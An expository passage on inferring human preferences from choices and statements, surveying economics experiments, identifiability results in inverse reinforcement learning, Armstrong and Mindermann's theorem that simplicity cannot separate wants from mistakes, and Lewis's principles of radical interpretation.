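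Four of the six types offer $5, so an observer who sees only that offer learns little about the proposer's motive. If the observer also knows what the proposer believed, an offer of $5 indicates fairness under the first belief and selfishness under the third. Under the second belief, the observer still can't tell the motive, because fair and selfish proposers would both offer $5.

Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible. A student deciding whether to go to college would need to know how much college would raise her earnings, and labour economists with large datasets still disagree about that. The assumption can also lead to serious mistakes. If students ignore their own ability when they predict their earnings, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may wrongly conclude that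 they do not care about earnings.

Manski's alternative is to ask people for probabilities directly. Their answers are claims, and people can get them wrong or misreport them. But most people probably have less reason to lie about how likely a stranger is to accept $3 than about how generous they themselves are.

In *Measuring Inequity Aversion in a Heterogeneous Population*, Bellemare, Kröger and van Soest (2008) tried this with a representative sample of the Dutch population. In their ultimatum game, 377 proposers chose among eight ways of dividing 10 euros with a responder. The researchers left out the equal split to force proposers to offer more or less than half. Another 335 people said which of the eight offers they would accept. The proposers also estimated how many people out of 100 would accept each offer.

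In the choice model, a proposer picks the offer with the highest value of

Q × v + random error

where Q is her own estimate of the chance of acceptance and v is her utility if the responder accepts. The utility depends on her payoff and on how much she dislikes being behind or ahead, as in many of the functions that Stanley and colleagues compared.

The proposers' estimates differed substantially from the real acceptance rates, so it would have been wrong to assume rational expectations. The model that used the reported beliefs also predicted choices better than one that assumed rational expectations. Bellemare and colleagues then used the estimated preferences to predict the choices of 260 other people in a dictator game, where the responder has to take whatever the proposer gives. The predictions were very close to the actual choices. The dictator game is a good test of the preference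 estimates because beliefs about acceptance don't matter when nobody can refuse.

The researchers asked proposers about their beliefs after they had made their offers, so that the questions would not affect the offers, but this means the offers could affect the answers. A generous proposer who would rather not look soft could say that she had expected people to refuse anything less. Bellemare and colleagues allow beliefs and preferences to be correlated, and find that more optimistic proposers are less bothered by receiving less than the other player. This accounts for optimists having different preferences, but may not account for people who adjust their reported beliefs to fit the offers they have just made.

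### Paying for a limit on one's own phone

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) ran a real version of the smoker's scheme in *Digital Addiction*. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and used an app to record how long each person spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day on them.

The researchers collected several kinds of evidence over 12 weeks. They let some randomly chosen participants set hard-to-override daily time limits for each app. They paid others $2.50 for each hour they cut from their phone use during one three-week period. They also asked participants whether they used their phones too much, and gave them a small reward for accurately predicting their future use.

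In their model, a person planning ahead values x hours of use at u(x), but when the time comes she chooses as if it were worth

u(x) + γx

where γ is the strength of temptation in dollars per hour. The estimate combines the evidence in four steps:

1. The payment of $2.50 an hour reduced use by 56 minutes a day. At that rate, reducing use by a full hour would take a payment of about $2.68 an hour.
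2. In the first three weeks, access to the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day. If the limits remove all temptation, γ is 2.68 × 24.3/60, or about $1.09 an hour.
3. Participants without limits or payments used the apps for 6.1 minutes a day more than they had predicted. By the same conversion, they failed to foresee about $0.27 of the $1.09, a quarter of their temptation.
4. After the payments ended, the people who had received them still used the apps less, by 19 minutes a day in the next three weeks and 12 in the three weeks after that. Lower use therefore weakens the habit, which lowers use further. In the long run, this roughly doubles the effect of removing temptation, from 24 to 48 minutes a day.

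On this estimate, people would use these apps 31% less if they had no problems with self-control.

People's use of the limits supports this interpretation. Setting a limit was optional, but 78% of the people who could set one still had limits tight enough to matter in the last three weeks. On average, people gave up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. In a simple version of the model, temptation costs a person $4.62 over the same period, so the valuations and the changes in use roughly agree.

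Participants who said they wanted to cut down also tended to set tighter limits and to value them more. A wish to please the researchers might explain some of this, but participants would have had to keep it up for weeks and give up money. In the table for the smoker, the claim and the payment were also more convincing together than either alone.

Some results fit less well. The model predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as habits weaken, but the effect shrank slightly. About half of the time that the limits saved on these apps went to other apps on the phone. The surveys also guided people through setting limits that matched the use they had described as ideal, and Allcott and colleagues suspect that the feature alone would have had less effect. However, most of their alternative ways of estimating temptation gave higher figures, up to about $3 an hour.

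The calculation also assumes that the plan a person makes in advance shows what she prefers, and that anything beyond it is temptation. If she sets a limit on Monday and exceeds it on Tuesday night during a good conversation with an old friend, she would count as having given in. The data cannot justify this assumption, since the record would be the same whether she gave in to temptation or preferred to keep talking.

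*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a recent brief by the same researchers, restates these findings and adds that short videos have become much more popular since 2020, which may have changed how addictive the platforms are. It also reports that lack of self-control adds less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An observer could use this spread as a prior, but would be wrong to assume that any particular person wants to use her phone a third less.

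### One signal as an anchor

Online platforms record far more choices than statements about what people want. A user may click on a post because she likes it, because it makes her angry, or to find out what it is. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) used one explicit statement to interpret users' other behavior on Twitter. Users could dismiss a notification by clicking "See less often". The researchers assumed that nobody who values a notification ever does this, and they called the click an anchor.

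For any behaviour b, such as watching a video, it follows that

P(does not value it | b) = P(clicks "See less often" | b) / P(clicks "See less often" | b, does not value it)

The platform can observe the numerator. Suppose 0.5% of people who watch the video click "See less often", and 2% of viewers who don't value the notification would click it. Then the probability that a viewer doesn't value the notification is 0.5/2, or 25%, so the probability that she does is 75%.

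The denominator is harder to get right, and falsely assuming independence makes it badly wrong. Many people open a notification to find out what it is before they dismiss it. Suppose 3% of those who open one click "See less often". If the observer still divides by 2%, the probability that they don't value it comes out as 150%, and the probability that they do as minus 50%. If the observer takes into account that people who open a notification and don't value it click more often, say 10% of the time, the answer is a sensible 70%.

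Milli and colleagues, who had this problem, compared three models on three days of data covering all users' interactions with such notifications. The simplest model assumes that all behaviours are independent of one another, given whether the user values the notification. The second adds the steps that the platform requires, such as opening a notification before replying. The full model also allows opening or clicking on a notification to make "See less often" more likely. The researchers set negative results to zero, and the probability that a user valued a notification, before any behaviour was observed, was 0.5.

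| Probability that the user values the notification, if she | All behaviours independent | With required steps | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| clicks on it in the app | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| opens it from the home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| watches the video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| stays on the tweet for over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| replies | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

In the first two models, most signs of interest count against the notification. The full model reverses this and also captures combinations of behaviours that a fixed score for each behaviour would miss. A long session in the app raises the probability to 0.91 for someone who opened the notification from her home screen. The probability is 0.64 for someone who clicked on it while already in the app, since she might have stayed anyway.

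Choosing an anchor involves a claim model, because it assumes something about what people mean when they click a button. Milli and colleagues decided against the "favourite" button because people also press it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation politely. "See less often" is less ambiguous, though someone might click it on a good notification just because they are getting too many.

To estimate the denominator, the researchers made a second assumption, which gets less attention but matters just as much. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with others that its algorithm had chosen, and assumed that users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones. They call this a rough estimate and warn that an algorithm trained to attract clicks may increase clicks without providing more value.

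Milli and colleagues also had no independent measure of value to check their results against. They judged the full model by whether its ranking of behaviours looked reasonable, which is a weak test, especially as they mention that people reply to tweets out of anger. They suggest comparing the estimates with surveys that ask users which content they value.

In an audit of Twitter's algorithm, published in 2025, Milli and a different group of colleagues asked users about tweets the algorithm had picked for them. Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked. Ranking tweets by what users said they wanted reduced angry and partisan content, but it may also have shown people more tweets they already agreed with.

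## Why behaviour alone does not determine preferences

An observer who knew everything a person would ever do could still find many utility functions that fit that behaviour. Some of these functions differ only in their units. Others predict different behaviour in situations the observer hasn't seen, so observing the person in more varied situations can distinguish them. In the worst cases, two functions rank everything in opposite orders, but both fit every action the person would take in any situation.

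### Differences that do no harm

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider an observer who watches someone act perfectly on an unknown reward function, the reinforcement learning term for a utility function. Rescaling the rewards does not change behaviour, so the person acts the same whether four places have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 or of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh prove that two reward functions that differ in any other way lead to different behaviour in at least one environment. The observer can therefore set the worst place to 0 and the best to 1, and lose only the ability to compare how strongly different people want things.

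Amin and Singh make one exception, for a person who is indifferent between all outcomes. Any behaviour is optimal for her, so no experiment can rule out that someone is indifferent and only happens to act as if she had preferences.

An observer who watches a person in only one environment can infer less about their preferences. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which reward functions remain possible given unlimited data of various kinds. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. For example, we could assign a number to every place on a map, with 0 at each shop, and add the change in that number to the reward for each step. If we ignore discounting, these additions have the same total along every route from the same starting point to a shop, so they can't change which route is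 best. An observer who sees a woman walk to the bakery therefore can't tell whether she enjoys getting closer with every step or only cares about arriving.

Skalse and colleagues point out that an ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer to the observer's question. For example, someone who only wants to suggest the best route doesn't need to know which reward function is right if they all favour the same route. They find that most kinds of data are good enough for choosing the best actions in the environment where the observer collected the data. Comparisons without any errors are an exception, because they reveal only the order of the options. Comparisons with Boltzmann errors reveal more, because the frequency of the errors shows how far apart the options are in value.

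### Differences that new situations reveal

The ambiguity becomes a problem when the observer applies the inferred preferences to a different situation. Suppose a restaurant serves fish on half its evenings and steak on the other half, and diners find out which only after they sit down. A woman's choices show that an evening there is worth 5 to her on average. Fish might be worth 10 and steak 0, or the reverse, or both might be worth 5. If the restaurant starts serving fish every night, a visit would be worth 10, 0 or 5 to her, depending on which of these is true.

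Even a small change in the probabilities of an action's outcomes can leave its value unknown. Suppose an action leads to either fish, worth 5 + x, or steak, worth 5 − x. When the two are equally likely, the average is 5 whatever x is. When fish becomes 60% likely, the average is 5 + 0.2x, which could be any number if there is no limit on x. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if rewards can depend on how an action turns out, an observer can learn essentially nothing from data from one environment about the value of an action whose probabilities have changed.

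They also prove that combining two kinds of data leaves less ambiguity than using either alone, provided that each rules out something the other allows. But most kinds of data they studied leave similar ambiguities when collected in the same environment, so they suggest collecting data from several environments.

Amin and Singh use mazes to illustrate how changing a person's environment can reveal more about her preferences. If she always takes a shortest path to a place x, she may want only x, or she may also like y, which lies on some of those paths. Changing the walls can show that she likes y. If she then goes to y when it is four steps away and x is eleven, the observer also learns something about how much she likes each.

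An experimenter who could arrange any environment would need surprisingly few experiments:

1. Offer the person choices between pairs of places until the best and worst are known.
2. For each other place, let her either stay there or take a gamble between the best and the worst.
3. Adjust the odds until she is indifferent. If this happens when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best place, the place is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

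Halving the range of possible values each round gives an answer to within 0.01 after seven rounds, and one experiment can test all the places at once. The number of experiments therefore grows only logarithmically with the number of places and the precision required. By contrast, in simulations on a grid of 100 squares with rewards of up to 10, the best method that used a single maze made errors of more than 5.

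Experimenters can't rearrange people's lives like this, but sometimes one extra choice is enough. When a fundraiser knocks on the door, one person gives $5 because she likes the charity, and another gives $5 because she finds it embarrassing to refuse. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, represent the two motives in a single utility function. In simplified form, the utility of giving an amount g is

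U(g) = u(W − g) + a v(g) − S max(g₀ − g, 0)

W is the person's wealth, a is her altruism towards the charity, and S is the social pressure she feels for giving less than g₀. The last term applies only if she opens the door. We can't distinguish a high a from a high S using donations alone, but we can if she is told when the fundraiser is coming. An altruist will then try to be at home, while someone who gives under pressure will try to avoid the visit.

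In 2008, researchers sent fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago on behalf of either a well-known local children's hospital or an unfamiliar charity from another state. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States*, lists three groups. The first group, of 3,166 households, got no warning. The second, of 3,432, found a flyer on the doorknob a day earlier that gave the hour of the visit. The third, of 1,070, got a flyer that also had a box to tick if they did not want to be disturbed.

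| | No flyer | Flyer | Flyer with a box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the door | 41% | about 37% | about 32% |
| Gave to the hospital | 7% | no reduction | about 5% |
| Gave to the other charity | 5% | no reduction | about 3% |

People avoided the fundraisers when they could, and fewer gave when they could opt out by ticking a box. Only donations of $10 or less fell, and these are the most likely to come from social pressure. Larger donations rose slightly, but not significantly. The simple flyer left giving unchanged, probably because it attracted some altruists and deterred some reluctant givers.

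To estimate a and S from these results, the researchers also had to know how readily people change their plans to be at home. They measured this by offering another 11,900 households up to $10 to complete a survey. They then estimated that 75% of the people they approached had no altruism towards the charities, and that refusing in person felt as bad as losing $3.75 when the request was for the hospital and $1.44 when it was for the other charity. The $1.44 estimate is only marginally significant. About half of those who gave would have preferred to avoid the visit.

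DellaVigna and colleagues consider other explanations. A flyer might make a charity look second-rate, but that doesn't explain why only small donations fell. People might want to give but dislike spending time with a fundraiser. In that case, some should have sent money instead, but only one household gave by mail or online. The conclusion still relies on the model's assumption that people know their own preferences and foresee how they will respond to pressure. Someone who doesn't foresee their response will ignore the flyer, open the door and give, just as an altruist would.

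### Beliefs and patience

Seeing more of a person's choices helps an observer less if the observer doesn't know what she believed when she made them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives an example from poker. A woman playing against Bob has a full house, and only one possible hand, four tens, would beat it. That hand is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She can fold, which means giving up, or call, which means they compare cards and the better hand wins the money.

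She may want the money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win.

| | She thinks Bob has a weaker hand | She thinks Bob has four tens |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | calls | folds |
| She wants Bob to win | folds | calls |

Suppose a poker player calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and trust the odds, which favour her hand, or she may want Bob to win and trust her reading of his confidence, which suggests that his hand is better. Her call rules out the other two combinations of motive and belief, but it leaves both motives possible.

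Watching more hands won't necessarily show whether she wants to win. Suppose she stands to win or lose the same amount each time, and let P be the probability she gives to winning. She calls when P is above one half if she wants the money, or below one half if she wants to lose. A skilled player who wants to win will therefore make the same calls as a hopeless player who wants to lose and believes 1 − P whenever the skilled player believes P. We dismiss the hopeless player because we assume that poker players can read their cards, but that assumption doesn't come from the record of calls. Manski's remedy would be to ask her what she thought Bob was holding, but poker and romance both give people reasons to hide what they think.

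Patience raises a similar problem. Suppose a student studies on 73% of evenings and goes out on the rest. Let u be how much more she enjoys studying than going out, F the later benefit of an evening's study, and δ her discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that shows how much weight she gives to the future. Studying is then better for her by u + δF. Under the Boltzmann rule with a precision of 1, a figure of 73% means that u + δF is 1. If F is 4, several combinations fit:

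| Discount factor δ | Enjoyment of studying u | Evenings spent studying | The same, if a prize raises F to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 73% | 88% |
| 0.9 | −2.6 | 73% | 94% |

She may love studying and ignore the future, or dislike it and be very patient. Watching her for another ten years under the same conditions would only make the 73% estimate more precise.

Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, prove for a broad class of economic models that choices alone do not determine preferences. For any discount factor, any distribution of the random influences on choice, and any utilities for one reference option, exactly one set of utilities for the other options fits the data. Any discount factor can therefore explain the same choices, given suitable utilities. They credit Manski with the earlier result that for any model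 in which people plan ahead, some model in which they ignore the future fits equally well.

The last column of the table shows that the three explanations predict different behaviour when there is a prize for good results, as long as the prize doesn't change how much the student enjoys studying. Economists call this kind of assumption an exclusion restriction. It is enough to tell the explanations apart in this simple example, but Abbring (2020) shows that in general such a restriction can leave several discount factors possible. According to Abbring, researchers usually fix the discount factor in advance. Komarova, Sanches and colleagues (2018) note that, until recently, most results showing how to identify people's payoffs assumed that the other parts of the model were known.

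### Any preferences fit any behaviour

All of these results assume a good deal about how people choose. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what an observer could infer without such assumptions. They set aside the difficulty of collecting data by imagining an observer who already knows the person's complete policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation.

They divide the explanation of her behaviour into two parts. The reward function R represents what she wants. The planner p is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all her reasoning, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits her behaviour if

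p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so a person's behaviour alone does not rule out any reward function.

The opera lover provides an example with two situations and two actions. Suppose she goes to the opera whenever someone gives her a ticket, and stays at home whenever she would have to pay. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three simple pairs that fit any policy. Applied to hers, they give these rewards:

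| | Goes, ticket free | Stays, ticket free | Goes, has to pay | Stays, has to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anti-greedy | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The indifferent planner ignores the rewards and has her go when the ticket is free and stay when it is not. The greedy planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the anti-greedy planner picks the action with the lowest. Each gives the same behaviour as the indifferent planner, provided the two are paired with opposite rewards. So she may care about nothing, always do exactly what she wants, or always do the opposite.

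Nobody would believe the first or third explanation, but more plausible ones conflict just as much. Perhaps she loves opera but is irrationally stingy, so her mistake is to stay at home when she has to pay. Or perhaps she dislikes opera but can't refuse a gift, so her mistake is to go when the ticket is free. Someone who wanted to help her might buy her a season ticket if they thought she loved opera, or help her turn down free tickets if they thought she disliked it.

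Different accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour, and this is a worse problem than similar ones in science. The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could favour either this theory or general relativity, but it doesn't matter which we use, because they give the same predictions. The choice between accounts of preferences does matter, because an AI system may do very different things depending on which one it acts on. One commenter gives the example of someone who drinks a lot of coffee, who may want it, or may want to drink less but be unable to wake up without it.

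Armstrong and Mindermann also give a bound on how badly an assistant could do. The regret of a policy under reward function R is the difference between the expected reward of the best policy and its own. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved in 2017 that whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function:

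max Reg(π, R) over all R ≥ ½ × max Reg(π′, R) over all π′ and R

A short argument shows why. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so for every reward function R, the opposite function −R is also possible. Write V(π, R) for the expected reward of policy π, and V*(R) for that of the best policy. Since V(π, −R) = −V(π, R), the two regrets add up to

Reg(π, R) + Reg(π, −R) = V*(R) + V*(−R)

The best policy for −R is the worst one for R, so the right-hand side is the gap between the best and worst policies under R. If two regrets add up to this gap, one of them must be at least half of it. Choosing the R with the largest gap gives the bound.

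For example, suppose an assistant must book either the opera or a quiet evening for someone who values one of them at 1 and the other at −1. The wrong booking has a regret of 2. Tossing a coin has an expected regret of 1 whichever she prefers, and no other method guarantees less.

The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that an assistant will do badly on average. An observer with good reason to think the woman probably loves opera could book it and expect little regret. But that reason would have to come from the prior, since every reward function fits her behaviour.

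### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually choose the simplest. Freeman's scheme for an AI that acts on what people want relied on the same approach. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this approach fails when inferring preferences from behaviour.

They measure the complexity K of an explanation by the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. This is its Kolmogorov complexity. A simplicity prior gives each explanation a weight of about 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. The argument has four steps:

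1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. Any pair that fits must therefore be at least about as complex as the policy itself.
2. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the three simple pairs. To build the greedy pair, for example, a program gives a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else, and then picks the action with the highest reward. These pairs are therefore barely more complex than the policy, and close to the simplest explanations possible.
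3. Take any sensible pair (p, R) and reverse it, so that the reward function is −R and the new planner changes the sign of any reward function before passing it to p. The two changes cancel, and behaviour stays the same. The reversed pair is only a couple of minus signs longer, so simplicity can't tell what a person wants from the exact opposite.
4. A sensible pair is probably much more complex than the three simple ones, so the prior favours the simple ones.

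Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second and third steps under a condition on the programming language. They argue for the fourth but call it a conjecture, partly because nobody has a formal definition of "sensible". They take the word to mean agreeing with human judgements about when people are being rational.

The fourth step is easier to see in terms of information. Up to small corrections,

K(p, R) = K(π) + K(p, R | π)

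The last term is the information needed to separate her wants from her mistakes once we know everything she does. For the three simple pairs it is close to zero. If it is 20 bits for the sensible pair, the prior favours each simple pair over it by 2²⁰, or about a million to one. All the pairs predict the same behaviour, so no observation will change that ratio.

A theory of motivation and a set of preferences must together reproduce a person's whole policy, including details such as how she stirs her tea. The pair therefore contains all the information in her behaviour, even though her preferences alone may contain far less. The remaining question is how much more information the pair needs.

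Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that separating a person's preferences from their mistakes takes a lot of information beyond their behaviour, and they give several reasons. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A complete account has to specify how strong this effect is for each person and product, and therefore how much of each price is a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people within one culture disagree about which choices between gambles are rational. If we could derive these judgements from behaviour by a simple rule, we would expect more agreement, and philosophers and economists would probably have found the rule by now. These reasons make the conjecture plausible, but they don't show how many bits of information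 are needed.

The result also depends on the programming language. A language could use the string "00" for the sensible pair and require a very long program for every other pair. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a reward function, add at most a small number of bits. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify, but researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language and rely on intuition to judge how small the number must be. Choosing a special language that favours the sensible pair would only hide the assumption about people in the language's design.

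Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem either. Freeman's speed prior also favours explanations that a computer can run quickly, but the indifferent planner doesn't use the rewards, so it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Limiting only the complexity of the reward function leaves the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all zero. Limiting only the complexity of the planner leaves the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a pair that combines the indifferent planner in some situations with the greedy planner in the others could still meet this requirement.

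The shortest program that reproduces a person's policy may well compute her actions from something like goals and beliefs. But the indifferent planner can contain that same program without any of it counting as her preferences. Simplicity might help an observer find the process that produces her actions, but not decide which parts of it to call wants and which to call errors.

### Statements are behaviour too

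The theorem still applies when we take into account what people say, because speech is behaviour. A complete policy includes everything a person would say in every situation. If the opera lover says she loves opera but can't afford it, the planner has to reproduce those words as well as her evenings at home, and the three simple planners can easily do both.

Claims can still be excellent evidence of preferences, but only if the observer assumes something about how what people say relates to what they want. The smoker's statement that he wished he didn't smoke was evidence that he wanted to quit only because the observer assumed that reluctant smokers say this more often than contented ones. Under the opposite assumption, the same statement would have been evidence that he wanted to smoke. He could add that he really means it, but an observer who thinks he speaks to disguise his wishes wouldn't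 believe that either.

Observers can check some claims against behaviour, for example by finding out whether people who say they will buy a ticket do so. This shows how well claims predict choices, but if someone says she will buy a ticket and then stays at home, observers still don't know whether she was insincere or failed to do what she wanted. The same is true when someone breaks a resolution to exercise.

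Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people's judgements about which of their own actions were mistakes are also unstable. People assess their values differently when survey questions are asked in a different order. In a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. An observer who relies on these judgements therefore has to decide which ones to trust, and in what circumstances.

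The proposal therefore needs a claim model, an assumption about how people's claims relate to their preferences, before it can learn from those claims. This assumption can be simple. Most of us assume that people usually mean what they say when they have no reason to hide it, and if so, we can learn more about a person's preferences from one sentence than from years of watching them.

### Objections and a look inside

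NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), published three reviewers' comments on a draft of the paper. One reviewer complained that the draft made strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on people. This reviewer also thought the ambiguity was already well known and that existing methods performed well enough despite it.

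The complaint about experiments doesn't affect the first theorem, which is a matter of logic, but it has some force against the conjecture about complexity, which depends on what people are like. Pointing to a machine's performance is a good reply when the machine only has to imitate someone who is good at a task. The reply is weaker when the machine has to do better than the person or handle a new situation, because it then has to separate the person's actions that it should copy from those it should correct.

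Another reviewer thought the insight about simplicity was new and important, but pointed out that the regret bound repeated the result by Everitt and colleagues. The reviewer also found it a strong and unjustified assumption that a sensible explanation is complex even given the policy. The explanation in the researchers' reply convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score but still saw little novelty in the regret bound.

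Another way to resist the conclusion is to look at what happens in a person's brain, since the theorem concerns only which situations lead to which actions. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix, where they imagine that the poker player runs one of two short programs. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The second estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Either program would make her call in this hand, but anyone who could read the code would conclude that she wants the money if she runs the first and wants Bob to win if she runs the second.

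This conclusion relies on the names in the code. A variable called "probability of winning" might hold something else, and brain activity has no labels. To read preferences from a brain, an observer would need to know which activity represents an estimate, which a want, and which a passing urge. Ordinary experiments could provide some of this knowledge. If one pattern of activity changed whenever the player saw new cards, and another changed whenever she stopped caring about money, that would be good evidence that the first was the belief and the second the want. But the experimenter would need some other way of knowing that she had stopped caring.

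How much studying the brain could help depends partly on what a preference is. Mentalists such as Dietrich and List hold that preferences are real states that help to cause choices. If they are right, two explanations can fit the same behaviour while only one describes those states correctly, and studying the brain could in principle show which one does. For example, it could rule out the anti-greedy planner if nothing in the player's brain searched for the worst option. But a complete map of Jack's brain would presumably show both his craving for cigarettes and his considered wish to quit, each with some influence on what he does, and an observer could not determine from the map which of them to count as his preference.

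## Assumptions that separate preferences from mistakes

People judge every day which of their friends' actions show what those friends want and which are mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since any set of preferences can fit any behaviour, these judgements must rest partly on something other than observation. Armstrong's forum post *Normative assumptions* gives that name to assumptions that favour one explanation of a person over another when both predict the same behaviour. For example, an observer might assume that people regret their mistakes. If Jack regrets every cigarette, the observer can treat quitting as his preference and smoking as a mistake.

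### Charity

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked how to interpret someone who speaks an unknown language. Suppose a man says the same unfamiliar words whenever it rains. They probably mean that it is raining, assuming he believes that it is raining and says what he believes. If an interpreter could attribute any beliefs to him, any meaning would fit his words.

The philosopher Donald Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter looks for a reading that makes the speaker mostly rational and mostly right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, which concerns how the speaker's beliefs fit together, and correspondence, which concerns how they fit the world.

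Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, asked how to interpret a whole person, whom he called Karl. Suppose we know every physical fact about Karl, including how he would move in other circumstances, but nothing about his mind. Lewis proposed six principles for working out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words:

- **Charity:** Karl believes and wants what he ought to, in our opinion, given the life he has led.
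- **Rationalization:** his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to state this as choosing the action with the highest expected utility.
- **Truthfulness:** Karl and the people he talks to try to say what is true, and expect this of each other.
- **Generativity:** a finite and fairly simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences.
- **Manifestation:** what he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive or keep a secret.
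- **Triangle:** his beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Charity and Rationalization do the most to narrow down what a person prefers. Rationalization counts against the theory that the opera lover cares about nothing and the theory that she always does the opposite of what she wants, because neither gives her a good reason for anything she does. It doesn't count against the theory that she wants each of her actions for its own sake, since she would then always do what she wants, but Charity counts against that theory because few of us want things that way.

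Lewis distinguished a crude form of charity from a better one. Crude charity gives Karl our own beliefs and desires wherever possible. The better form looks for one method of learning, f, and one set of basic values, g, that would roughly account for both him and us:

f(our evidence) ≈ our beliefs, and f(Karl's evidence) ≈ Karl's beliefs

g(our beliefs) ≈ our desires, and g(Karl's beliefs) ≈ Karl's desires

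The difference matters for Harsanyi's pneumonia patient, Ron, who asks for the wrong medicine. If we assumed that he shared our belief that medicine A works better, his request for B would suggest that he doesn't want to recover. The better form of charity lets us suppose that he has had bad information and wants to get well, as we would.

Lewis and Davidson also differed about where to begin. As Lewis describes it, Davidson's method starts with the sentences a speaker believes to be true, and works out what the sentences mean and what the speaker believes together. Lewis preferred to infer Karl's beliefs and desires from all his behaviour, including speech, and then work out what his sentences mean. He thought a method built on Davidson's would give too much weight to what people say and too little to the beliefs they show by acting.

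Mistakes other than false beliefs fit badly into this scheme. If Jack always does what has the highest expected utility for him, then he wants every cigarette he smokes. Lewis required people to conform to the principles only "more or less", so an observer could interpret Jack as somewhat irrational in order to attribute more sensible desires to him. But the principles do not specify how much irrationality to allow. Lewis suggested that the confused desires of a compulsive thief might be a case in which several compromises are equally good and nothing settles which is right.

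Lewis was more confident about cases without such conflicts. If someone proved that two sets of beliefs and desires could both perfectly fit all the principles found so far, he would conclude that some principles were still missing. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't refute this, because it allows planners that Lewis's principles would exclude. But Lewis called his view a credo and offered no proof of it. He was asking what makes an interpretation correct, and did not intend his principles as a practical method for finding one.

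In his 1983 *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis added that we should interpret Karl as a member of his kind. Lewis compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. If a hardware state stores a particular number in that model, it also stores that number in a defective calculator where the state has unusual effects. Similarly, a man might desire fame without ever seeking it, if he is in a state that makes most people seek it. Jack's wish to quit could then be genuine even if it never stopped him from smoking. But the observer would need to identify the state in Jack's brain and decide which group of people to compare him with.

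The main weakness of charity is that interpreters judge others by their own standard. An interpreter who would never choose avoidable pain might look for a false belief behind Freud's refusal of strong painkillers and miss his real reason, that he wanted to think clearly. Lewis allowed for differences in upbringing, such as learning to like raw eel, but only by telling us not to apply charity too strictly. Charity works like a hierarchical prior that pulls the estimate for each person towards a group average, but the group may contain only the interpreter and people who think like him.

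### Regret and shared judgements of irrationality

Observers can look for signs that people themselves recognise an error, such as regret, instead of relying on their own standards. If the operagoer comes home from a free performance wishing she had turned the ticket down, and we assume her regret is accurate, she probably dislikes opera and finds it hard to refuse a gift.

*Normative assumptions* distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about a decision. A woman who drives to work and gets stuck behind an accident may be sorry she didn't take the train, even though driving was a sensible choice. If she says she knew the road would be blocked and drove anyway, she regrets the decision itself. Only this second kind of regret is evidence that she chose irrationally.

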